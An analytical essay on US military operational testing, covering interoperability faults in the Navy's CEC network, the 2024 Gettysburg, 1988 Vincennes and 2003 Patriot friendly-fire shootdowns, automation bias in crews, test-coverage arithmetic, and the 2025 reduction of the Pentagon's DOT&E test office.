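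The new office could find faults more easily than it could get them fixed. Its original guidance left the repair procedure to a future instruction, which the Navy had still not written in 2001. The Navy's spending plan for fiscal year 2002 gave the tests no money. Fleet commanders helped restore enough money for a minimal program limited to air defence.

### Effective and suitable, with faults

After the 2001 evaluation, the test office, DOT&E, judged the shipboard version of CEC effective and suitable, and full-rate production began in 2002. The problems within carrier groups remained. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal year 2003 entry on the network, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, that CEC's manager could not solve some of them alone because they required changes to other combat systems. The Pentagon had told the Navy to pay for quick solutions, but DOT&E saw no evidence that most of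 them would be available soon.

A year later DOT&E reported that CEC's own tracking data were generally excellent, but that the older data links degraded the picture on operators' screens. Correcting the old designs would be "prohibitively expensive", so the Navy began re-engineering the combat systems instead. According to DOT&E, by fiscal year 2005 the Navy had corrected or eased most of the faults from the previous year's tests. In 2008 DOT&E still found faults in tracking and engagement, which it expected to last until the Navy had a better correlation system. In 2015 it reported that CEC fell short of its goals on measures including track continuity, identification accuracy and interoperability.

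Identical processing produces identical pictures only if every ship receives the same data. In the 2016 tests, DOT&E found that under certain conditions some messages did not reach every ship, which left the ships with inconsistent pictures and could affect the aiming of weapons. An older version of the Aegis combat system also put unnecessary load on the network when a ship carrying it was supplying tracks.

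DOT&E nevertheless continued to rate this version of CEC effective and suitable. Those ratings may well have been right, because a ship with imperfect shared data can defend itself better than a ship with none. But they covered only CEC, and no equivalent rating existed for a carrier group as a whole.

Newer versions have had less testing. In July 2023 the Navy tested CEC with a more recent version of Aegis, but DOT&E judged the test inadequate because missiles were in short supply and a radar aircraft was unreliable. In fiscal year 2024 the Navy did no operational testing of CEC on Aegis ships, and DOT&E had too little data to reach a verdict. In March 2025 the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Mustin tracked targets together over CEC. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reported that the exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC, although mechanical and electrical trouble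 aboard Chosin cut the test short.

Tests like these are hard to arrange because they need several working ships and aircraft at once. In 2002, the Navy brought forward one group's deployment, which delayed the evaluation of CEC's aircraft version by two years. In a December 2023 test on a Zumwalt-class destroyer, an equipment failure on one supporting unit kept testers from measuring how well CEC distributed data.

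### The night of 22 December 2024

Gettysburg commanded the air defence of a group led by the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On 21 December the group's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Early the next morning, two F/A-18 fighters were returning to the carrier when Gettysburg's crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The first missile destroyed its target after the two airmen had ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other fighter.

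The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that Link 16, the data link aircraft use to report their position and identity, had been deteriorating for weeks. According to Air Force Times, the link failed for about three hours that evening and came back about two hours before the shootdown. Task & Purpose reported that the ship also had a fault in the equipment that handled aircraft's reports of their own location.

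IFF was even less reliable. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who told investigators that IFF information was sometimes stale or missing and sometimes did not match CEC. The crew on duty during the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working, so an aircraft that did not reply looked more suspicious than it should have.

Other problems that night left the crew with less information with which to correct the mistake. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty. A new shift was taking over in the ship's control room. Officers on Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes, and observers aboard thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer supervising the battle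 for the group took almost five minutes to order a halt.

The ships also had little practice working together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The Navy had planned ten days of joint training at sea before the deployment but cut them to two because it was short of refuelling ships.

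Investigators mainly blamed Gettysburg's captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to poor training, cohesion and backup, and does not mention the equipment. But a Navy officer told reporters that the interoperability fault in IFF was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. A more careful captain might have held fire that night, but other ships would still have had the fault.

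Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, made more serious allegations in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that CEC was down that night, that software faults were delaying three kinds of identification message, and that the Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about them. The investigation later confirmed problems with IFF and location reports. Eyer's claim about what the Navy already knew depends on unnamed sources, so it deserves more caution.

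### What a test could have caught

| Problem | Could a test have caught it? |
|---|---|
| IFF replies not matching CEC tracks | Yes, with enough flights past a ship that had the same fault |
| Crew unaware that IFF had failed | Yes, if testers switched it off without warning an ordinary crew |
| Reduced radar coverage during a helicopter landing | Yes, in a scenario that combined a landing with an attack |
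| Link 16 outages | Partly: a test can reveal a design fault but not later deterioration on one ship |
| Gettysburg's absence from the strike planning | No, though a joint exercise might have |
| Slow order to stop firing | No, though a joint exercise might have |

The IFF fault was intermittent, so even a good test could have missed it. If, hypothetically, it affected 2 per cent of returning aircraft, testers would have a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 50 returns (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and would need about 150 returns to reach 95 per cent. They would also have to compare the ship's display with the true identity of every aircraft, because recording only whether missiles hit their targets would not show whether the system identified friendly aircraft correctly.

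There is no proof that the lack of an operational test in fiscal year 2024 led to the shootdown, because DOT&E's reports do not link Gettysburg to a particular software version. But a test of Chosin, a cruiser of the same class, revealed problems in both Aegis and CEC less than three months after the shootdown.

A test on another ship could not have replaced the practice that Gettysburg and the carrier's aircrews missed. The shortened training period was the best opportunity to find out how this particular group worked together. One official told investigators that there was never time to say "that does not work" and try something else. Crews who misunderstood their equipment's output also contributed to the USS Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

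### Why nobody can test every combination

In a group of *n* systems, each one can exchange data with *n* − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Ten systems have 45 pairs and twenty have 190, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of links to test.

Testing every pair of systems takes more work when each system exists in several versions. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and if each system has three versions, each pair has nine combinations, which makes 405 tests. Even these would miss faults that involve three or more systems, such as an old Aegis ship burdening a network that others rely on. To rule those out, testers would have to try every combination of versions across all ten systems. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which would take about 162 years at one a day. Three versions is a low estimate, since the Navy plans six within a single generation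 of Aegis software. The number of tests grows in the same way for drone boats that combine several companies' autonomy software.

The Navy's certification process avoids most of this work by testing only the group that is about to sail. That reduces 59,049 possible groups to one, but the result holds only while the ships and their software stay the same. In 2001 the Navy also introduced "difference" testing, which covers only new or modified elements. If one of ten systems changes, testers check its 9 links instead of all 45. This can miss problems, because a change can disturb links between unchanged systems, for example by slowing the network.

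Testers can also choose combinations of versions that cover many pairs at once. Four systems with three versions each can form 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pairing of versions. Testing those nine catches faults between two systems but may miss faults that occur only when three interact.

A more ambitious remedy is to connect every system to one common standard, so that ten systems need 10 checks instead of 45. CEC was an attempt at this, but ships still needed custom software to use it and kept their older data links. A fault in a shared design also affects every ship that uses it, as apparently happened with IFF, although one good test can then find it for the whole fleet.

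Laboratories on land make all these methods cheaper. They also remove the effects of the atmosphere on radar and radio, which makes software faults easier to trace but the tests less like conditions at sea. DOT&E called the Navy's linked laboratories useful in 2003 and 2004, but insisted that they could not replace tests with real ships and aircraft. The Navy is now building a new simulation of the Aegis combat system, which it expects to approve for use in fiscal year 2028. The interoperability program that began in 1998 also continued after losing funding early on. In its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the U.S. Navy requested about $17 million for the program for fiscal year 2020, less than a third of what it later spent on Aegis repairs after the shootdown.

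Some combinations of systems will always go to sea untested, so crews need to know quickly when a link between systems has failed. For example, a crew can check IFF by querying an aircraft whose identity it already knows. Several sailors on Gettysburg noticed IFF failures during the deployment, but nobody properly reported them up the chain of command.

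## USS Vincennes and Patriot: operators left out of the test

Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly fighters partly because the ship's identification data were faulty. In 1988 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, overlooked correct tracking data from the ship's computers and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Testers had probably put Aegis crews under too little stress to expose such errors. In 2003 crews of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, trusted false computer reports of incoming missiles and destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot testers had seen similar errors, but the Army had not acted on them.

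### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ships. Iran's air force also used the airport.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation and compared the crew's testimony with the Aegis tapes. The table draws on his findings in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

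| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Airliner 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator marks it as unknown and assumed hostile |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer says it may be an airliner |
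| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some of the crew later remember the aircraft starting to descend |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The captain's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 0654 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch; hit at 13,500 feet | Several of the crew later remember an aircraft at 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The error began with the ship's IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The airliner's transponder answered with a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft send and which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner. To query an aircraft by hand, the supervisor selected it on his screen, and the equipment then listened for replies from that spot, even after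 the aircraft had moved on. He left the spot over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attached the code to the wrong aircraft. The code may have come from a military plane on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea.

Another operator then labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens that Captain Rogers and his senior officers watched. These screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. That appeared only as a number on a smaller display at each console, so anyone checking whether an aircraft was climbing had to compare readings over time. Rogers did not usually read that display, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment off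 the desks. One of the large screens also showed the airliner's corridor as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. The airliner was inside the corridor, about 3.4 miles from the centre, but Rogers treated that distance as evidence that it was hostile.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor who coordinated track information began reporting that it was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested that he was unconsciously fitting the evidence to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also thought the sailor might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others mistook it for the altitude. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Aegis did not record until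 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell.

A changed track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. Some later accounts suggest that someone asked about 4474 and got data on a different aircraft. The tapes partly support this. At 0652 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and by then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though it never exceeded about 385. But 11,900 feet was higher than the airliner was then, so this reading alone would not have suggested a dive. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had the number at the same time, but someone could still have used the old number from memory. Nobody can settle the matter, because the tapes did not record what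 Rogers and his two most senior advisers did at their consoles.

### Whether Aegis worked as designed

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the system had worked as designed and added that the Navy had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. He thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the false altitude reports, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check the altitude reports, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

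Fogarty and Crowe nevertheless recommended changes to the equipment. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF listening spot follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and called for more work on fitting the displays to their users. These recommendations weaken the claim that only the people failed. Aegis may have met its specification, but the officers making the decision did not see the correct altitude.

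*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. Its examples include the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, had a simpler combat system, but two of its crew identified the aircraft as an airliner, and its captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. A more advanced system was evidently not essential for judging the aircraft correctly. But Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not heading towards it, so its crew had an easier job.

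Experience may also have misled the Vincennes crew. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only 2 were commercial. A crew used to those proportions would expect an unidentified aircraft from Iran to be military, even though more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

### What testers had asked of Aegis crews

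Twenty-three days after the shootdown, GAO published *Weapons Testing* (1988), a review of operational tests of six weapons, including the Aegis air-defence system for a new class of destroyer. GAO had begun the review the previous year. In all six tests, it found significant problems with the tactics testers used and with how realistically they stressed the equipment. In five, it also found significant problems with how realistically they stressed the crews, so the Aegis test was probably too easy for its crews.

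Across the six weapons, GAO found crews who already knew the test range or had received cues that removed the surprise. In four of them, the operators were also unusually skilled or experienced "golden crews". The Vincennes crew would probably not have made its mistakes in such a test, because those mistakes depended on surprise, a second fight and an ambiguous aircraft. In an earlier review, GAO had warned that the Navy and the Army would deploy Aegis cruisers and Patriot without fully demonstrating them under representative combat conditions. GAO was concerned about a shortage of simulated enemy jammers and aerial targets, but more of those would not have shown whether a crew could recognise an airliner.

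In May 1988, off the Philippines, the crew of Vincennes practiced picking out attacking aircraft from normal traffic near an American air base. The crew missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the Navy sent the ship there early. Fogarty judged the crew's training adequate, but he told the Navy that if it had to operate among airliners, "we must train to that environment". He suggested that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners and send the same codes, close to simulated attackers.

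### Patriot's automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He thought that a high degree of automation suited Safeguard's mission, but that Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where classification errors were much more likely.

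When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army later adapted Patriot to shoot down ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to control each step, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of relying on such automation and raised them with the people developing Patriot and its training, without success. The Army then cut training and used less experienced crews. Some of the same kinds of error occurred in operational tests before 2003.

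Hawley is describing his own foresight, so his account calls for some caution. But he says a member of the Army's investigating team told him the 1992 paper had predicted what happened. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about how the Army operated Patriot.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the crew. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several things that had gone wrong:

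- The Army had set Patriot's classification rules to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The rules were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF did not answer Patriot's encrypted query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- Patriot could also have sent an unencrypted query, but the battery had not loaded the codes.
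- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the crew had followed its procedures. The two accounts are compatible, but the American one covers less of Patriot's design and training. If the crew followed its procedures and still killed two allies, that is strong evidence that the procedures were flawed.

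Commanders then tried to add a safeguard by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Before the next shootdown, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

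An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The safeguard had also made the error easier to commit, because an order that sounded like preparation had become an order to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005) rated Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But the board found that the system's operating rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack rather than a war in which the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. The encrypted form of IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended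 giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, describes the Patriot crews fairly well, although they had little other evidence. It fits the Vincennes crew less well, because they accepted one machine's reading, the military IFF code, and then overlooked many correct readings from another machine. Advice to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655 but would not have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed a quick way to check a classification, and neither had been trained to do so routinely.

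*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If military crews behave the same way, a short introductory course on an AI targeting system could make them trust it more without helping them spot its errors. But the participants were members of the public who were not tired or in danger, so the study is weak evidence of how a trained crew would behave in combat.

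### Testing the crew and the machine together

If a machine misclassifies friendly aircraft and its crew sometimes acts on the error, the expected number of mistaken shootdowns is

S = N · f · p

Here N is the number of times the system observes a friendly aircraft, f is the chance that it classifies one as hostile, and p is the chance that the crew then lets it fire. The Defense Science Board estimated that N could have been in the millions in 2003. Suppose that N is 2 million and, using invented figures, that f is 1 in 200,000 and p is 20 per cent. The system then makes ten errors, and the crews let two of them become shootdowns.

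Testers would struggle to measure f by flying friendly aircraft past a battery, because they would need about 600,000 error-free observations to be 95 per cent confident that f was below 1 in 200,000. They can measure p much more easily by feeding false tracks into a simulator. If crews fired on 10 of 50 false tracks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p would run from about 11 to 33 per cent. Even that imprecise estimate would be enough to show that the crews were a poor safeguard.

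Such a test must also include real attacks, because otherwise a crew that never fires would get a perfect score. Suppose a new procedure cuts p from 20 to 5 per cent but raises the chance that the crew fails to engage a real missile from 1 to 10 per cent. In a war with nine missiles, expected shootdowns would fall from 2 to 0.5, while the expected number of missiles not engaged would rise from 0.09 to 0.9. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what the missiles carry. The Air Force faced a similar choice after the F/A-18 shootdown, when it barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, but Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

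The test also has to use ordinary crews. Hawley found that Patriot operators moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, so a test with experts would underestimate p. Crews who expect false tracks will be more suspicious than usual, so testers should make the tracks rare and unannounced. The most useful tracks are ambiguous ones, such as an airliner that is late and slightly off its route, or a friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed. Testers can recreate time pressure by giving the crew a minute to decide and a second fight to manage, but they can't recreate the fear of being killed.

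The test should also cover everyone involved in the decision. The order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown passed from a battalion headquarters to its batteries, so a test of one battery alone could not have revealed the misunderstanding. In one operational test of Patriot, testers had only one suitable flight simulator and could test only one battery at a time. Testers also need to record what each person, including the commander, looked at, said and did. The Vincennes tapes did not capture the commander's actions.

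A good test achieves little if nobody acts on the results. After 2003 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question its classifications. But according to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened crew training by 2017. Crews were still making errors like those of 2003 in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

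## The independent test office: its record and its reduction since 2025

Operational tests revealed dangerous errors in Patriot before the shootdowns of 2003, but the Army, which was buying the system, did not act on them. Congress had tried to deal with this conflict of interest twenty years earlier by creating the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to oversee the services' tests and report on them independently. In recent years the office has rated as effective only about half the weapons it assessed, but the Pentagon has seldom cancelled a weapon because of a poor rating alone. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to about a quarter of its authorised civilian posts.

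Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* traces the office's origin to the M16 rifle, which the military sent to Vietnam despite known problems with jamming and ammunition. In a letter to Hegseth, Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the Senate voted for the office by 91 to 5. They also named the Sergeant York gun as a reason for creating it, but the gun's decisive tests came in 1985, and the office's first director started only in April of that year. The gun was therefore one of the first weapons the office judged. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle. Live-fire testing means shooting at a weapon to see whether it and its crew would survive, or firing it to see what damage it does.

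### What the office can and cannot do

According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the test office approves the services' operational test plans for every program on its oversight list, observes the tests, and reports the results. By law, the list includes all major programs, and the director can add others.

The office cannot stop a purchase. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* states that no weapon can enter full production without the office's "signoff", but production can go ahead even if the director's report is unfavourable.

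The director has more influence before a test than after it. A major program cannot begin the operational test it needs for full production until the office approves the test plan. The director can therefore insist on harder targets or more realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's leaders can settle any dispute. Directors seldom refuse outright. From fiscal year 2010 to 2014, the office approved 620 test documents and disapproved 14, or about 2 per cent.

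After a test, the office depends on others to act on its reports. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former acquisition chief William LaPlante called the office "the hammer" because the services know it will tell Congress if they test badly.

### How often weapons pass

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) compares the year's verdicts with those of the previous nine years. The third verdict, survivability, covers how well a system withstands attack, including cyber attack.

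| Verdict | Fiscal years 2016–24 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89 of 167 (53%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Suitable | 77 of 159 (48%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Survivable | 40 of 132 (30%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The 2025 figures look worse for effectiveness and suitability, but they cover few systems. If each system still had a 53 per cent chance of being found effective, four or fewer out of 11 would pass in about one year in five. If the suitability rate were also unchanged, a result as low as 2025's would occur in about one year in 17. The office also judged another four of the 11 systems partially effective, which makes the comparison less clear.

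A pass rate near one half could mean that the weapons are poor or that the office is too strict. The office doesn't fail a system for every defect, since it kept rating the Navy's CEC network effective and suitable despite its faults. In its fiscal year 2015 report, it complained that many programs chose to enter operational testing with significant problems that earlier tests had revealed, so some of the failures did not surprise the people who managed the weapons.

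The tests often fall short too. In fiscal year 2025 the office considered only 16 of 26 test efforts fully adequate, a share similar to earlier years. In some cases the services had fielded a system before any operational testing, or had tested a different version from the one they fielded. Ten of the year's 28 evaluation reports lacked enough data for a full verdict.

The pass rates do not cover what happened to the weapons after testing. The nearest available figures come from a review of delayed programs by DOT&E (2011). Thirty-seven of them slipped by more than three years, but the Pentagon eventually cancelled only six. The National Research Council also found that test results alone rarely end a critical program. Together, these findings suggest that a weapon that tests badly is usually repaired or bought with known faults.

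### The argument over delay

Critics have long accused the office of delaying weapons programmes. Opponents in Congress tried and failed to abolish it in the defence bill for fiscal year 1996. A draft of the 2015 bill would have required it to avoid unnecessary delays, but that attempt also failed.

*After DOT&E* (Jones 2025), a paper for the Energetics Technology Center, reports that some program offices call the review process a "black box". They describe long waits, unclear standards of evidence and late demands for tests that nobody mentioned at the start. Service officials told GAO that the test office's working-level staff sometimes agreed to a plan that their superiors then rejected. They also thought some tests went further than necessary. Managers of two programs objected that the test office's reports obscured the fact that their systems had met requirements.

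The office replied that its reports clearly stated how each system performed against its requirements, but that it also had a duty to describe the system's limitations. It had found that several programs' requirements were not directly linked to mission success. The Sergeant York supports the office's point, because it met most of its specifications but failed to protect the troops around it.

GAO tried to measure the problem by asking the services which programs had had significant disputes with the office. They named 42 of the 454 programs on its list between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, or 9 per cent. The services had no obvious reason to hide their grievances, so the low number is fairly persuasive. It would miss managers who gave in to an unnecessary test without a fight, however. GAO then examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that the office had valid concerns in all of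 them. Only three had considerable effects on cost or schedule:

- **The Aegis test ship.** The office wanted the Navy to equip an unmanned test ship with the new version of Aegis. This would cost $320 million to $470 million, but the office thought the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The net cost would then be $90 million to $240 million.
- **The carrier Gerald R. Ford.** The office wanted a shock trial, in which the Navy sets off an explosive charge underwater near the ship, before the first deployment. The trial could delay deployment by one to six months. The Navy at first preferred to wait for the next carrier, which would have put off the results by five to seven years. Congress eventually required the more realistic trial, according to Jones.
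- **The F-35 fighter.** The office found that the Pentagon's test ranges could not reproduce current electronic threats. Resolving that dispute added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs.

These are large sums, but testing costs most programs far less. The office's study of 78 programs put the average extra cost of operational testing at about 1 per cent of total program cost. For a $5 billion program that is $50 million, due late in development, when money is often short. A manager may therefore find testing a heavy burden even if it is a small part of the program's total cost.

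The office also concluded in 2011 that problems found in testing delayed programs more often than the testing itself did. If a six-month test reveals a fault that takes 18 months to repair, the program slips by two years, but the test accounts for only six months of that. Without the test, users would have received the weapon sooner, but with the fault still in it. The office was defending its own work, but an independent assessment that the Pentagon's acquisition chief commissioned in the same year found no significant evidence that testers typically drove up costs or delayed programs.

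Jones has a better argument about software. Approving a detailed plan before a single large test makes sense for a missile whose design stays fixed for years, but it is awkward for software that changes every few weeks. A 2025 Senate proposal would have let some software programs proceed without advance approval while giving the office continuous access to their test data. This might well work better, and GAO also urged involving testers earlier in a December 2025 review of test policy. But the office would need analysts to examine that data, so the proposal gives little reason to employ fewer of them. Jones welcomed the 2025 reorganisation as an opportunity, but conceded in a footnote that GAO's findings strengthen the case that cutting the office for speed is "a false economy".

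### Hegseth's order

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, issued on 27 May 2025, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to deliver weapons quickly. He also ordered all contractor support to end within seven days and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

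A Pentagon directive had given the office six activities beyond its core legal role, including a program for reducing aircraft losses and a centre for testing countermeasures. These probably explain part of the predicted saving, because abolishing 96 posts would save only $24 million a year, even at $250,000 each. Most of the rest would have to come from contracts and programs. But the office still listed all six activities among its responsibilities in March 2026.

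The staff cuts also went well beyond those extra duties. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the four divisions that cover air, naval, land and space weapons went from 62 civilian posts to 17 (a 73 per cent cut), while the director's front office went from 17 to 7 (59 per cent). The weapons divisions employ the "action officers" who follow individual programs, which is the work the law requires. The claim of redundancy is weak here as well, because the office exists to check whether the services' own tests are realistic, and a service cannot independently check itself.

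The timing made some people suspect another motive. Bertrand reported in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that the office had put President Trump's Golden Dome missile shield on its oversight list in late April. Days later the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts appeared retaliatory. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said they had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". The timing is suggestive, but the evidence for a link is mainly that timing and the beliefs of unnamed officials. The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, also had doubts about the cuts, which he said would amount to a reversal of congressional policy.

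Hegseth gave a broader justification in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, troops are safer with a new weapon now than with a better-tested one in several years. That can be true of a cheap drone that soldiers use every day and its makers can repair within weeks. The argument is much less convincing for a missile interceptor, which may get no realistic trial until an enemy attacks.

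### How many people the office lost

Published accounts give different figures for the office's size before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. CBS News reported 118 civilians. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, including 12 from the military.

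| Before | After | Fall | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 30 | 76% | Authorised civilian posts |
| 118 | 30 | 75% | Civilian staff, according to CBS News |
| 106 | 30 | 72% | Filled civilian posts, compared with posts allowed afterwards |
| 94 | 45 | 52% | Civilian and military staff together |
| 89 | 30 | 66% | Civilian posts in GAO's table of divisions |

Warren and Norcross took their figure of 126 authorised posts from GAO's briefing. The divisions in GAO's table add up to only 89. The table appears to list only divisions that survived or had a successor, so the other 37 posts probably belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. The official's count of 82 civilians is harder to reconcile with the 106 filled posts, though some counts may include civilians on loan from the services, whom Hegseth sent back.

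The office later recovered some of its posts. It had 45 authorised civilian posts by September 2025 and the same number in January 2026, according to GAO. (The 45 in the table is a different count that includes military staff.) The cuts still unsettled the office for months, with six layoff notices between June and October.

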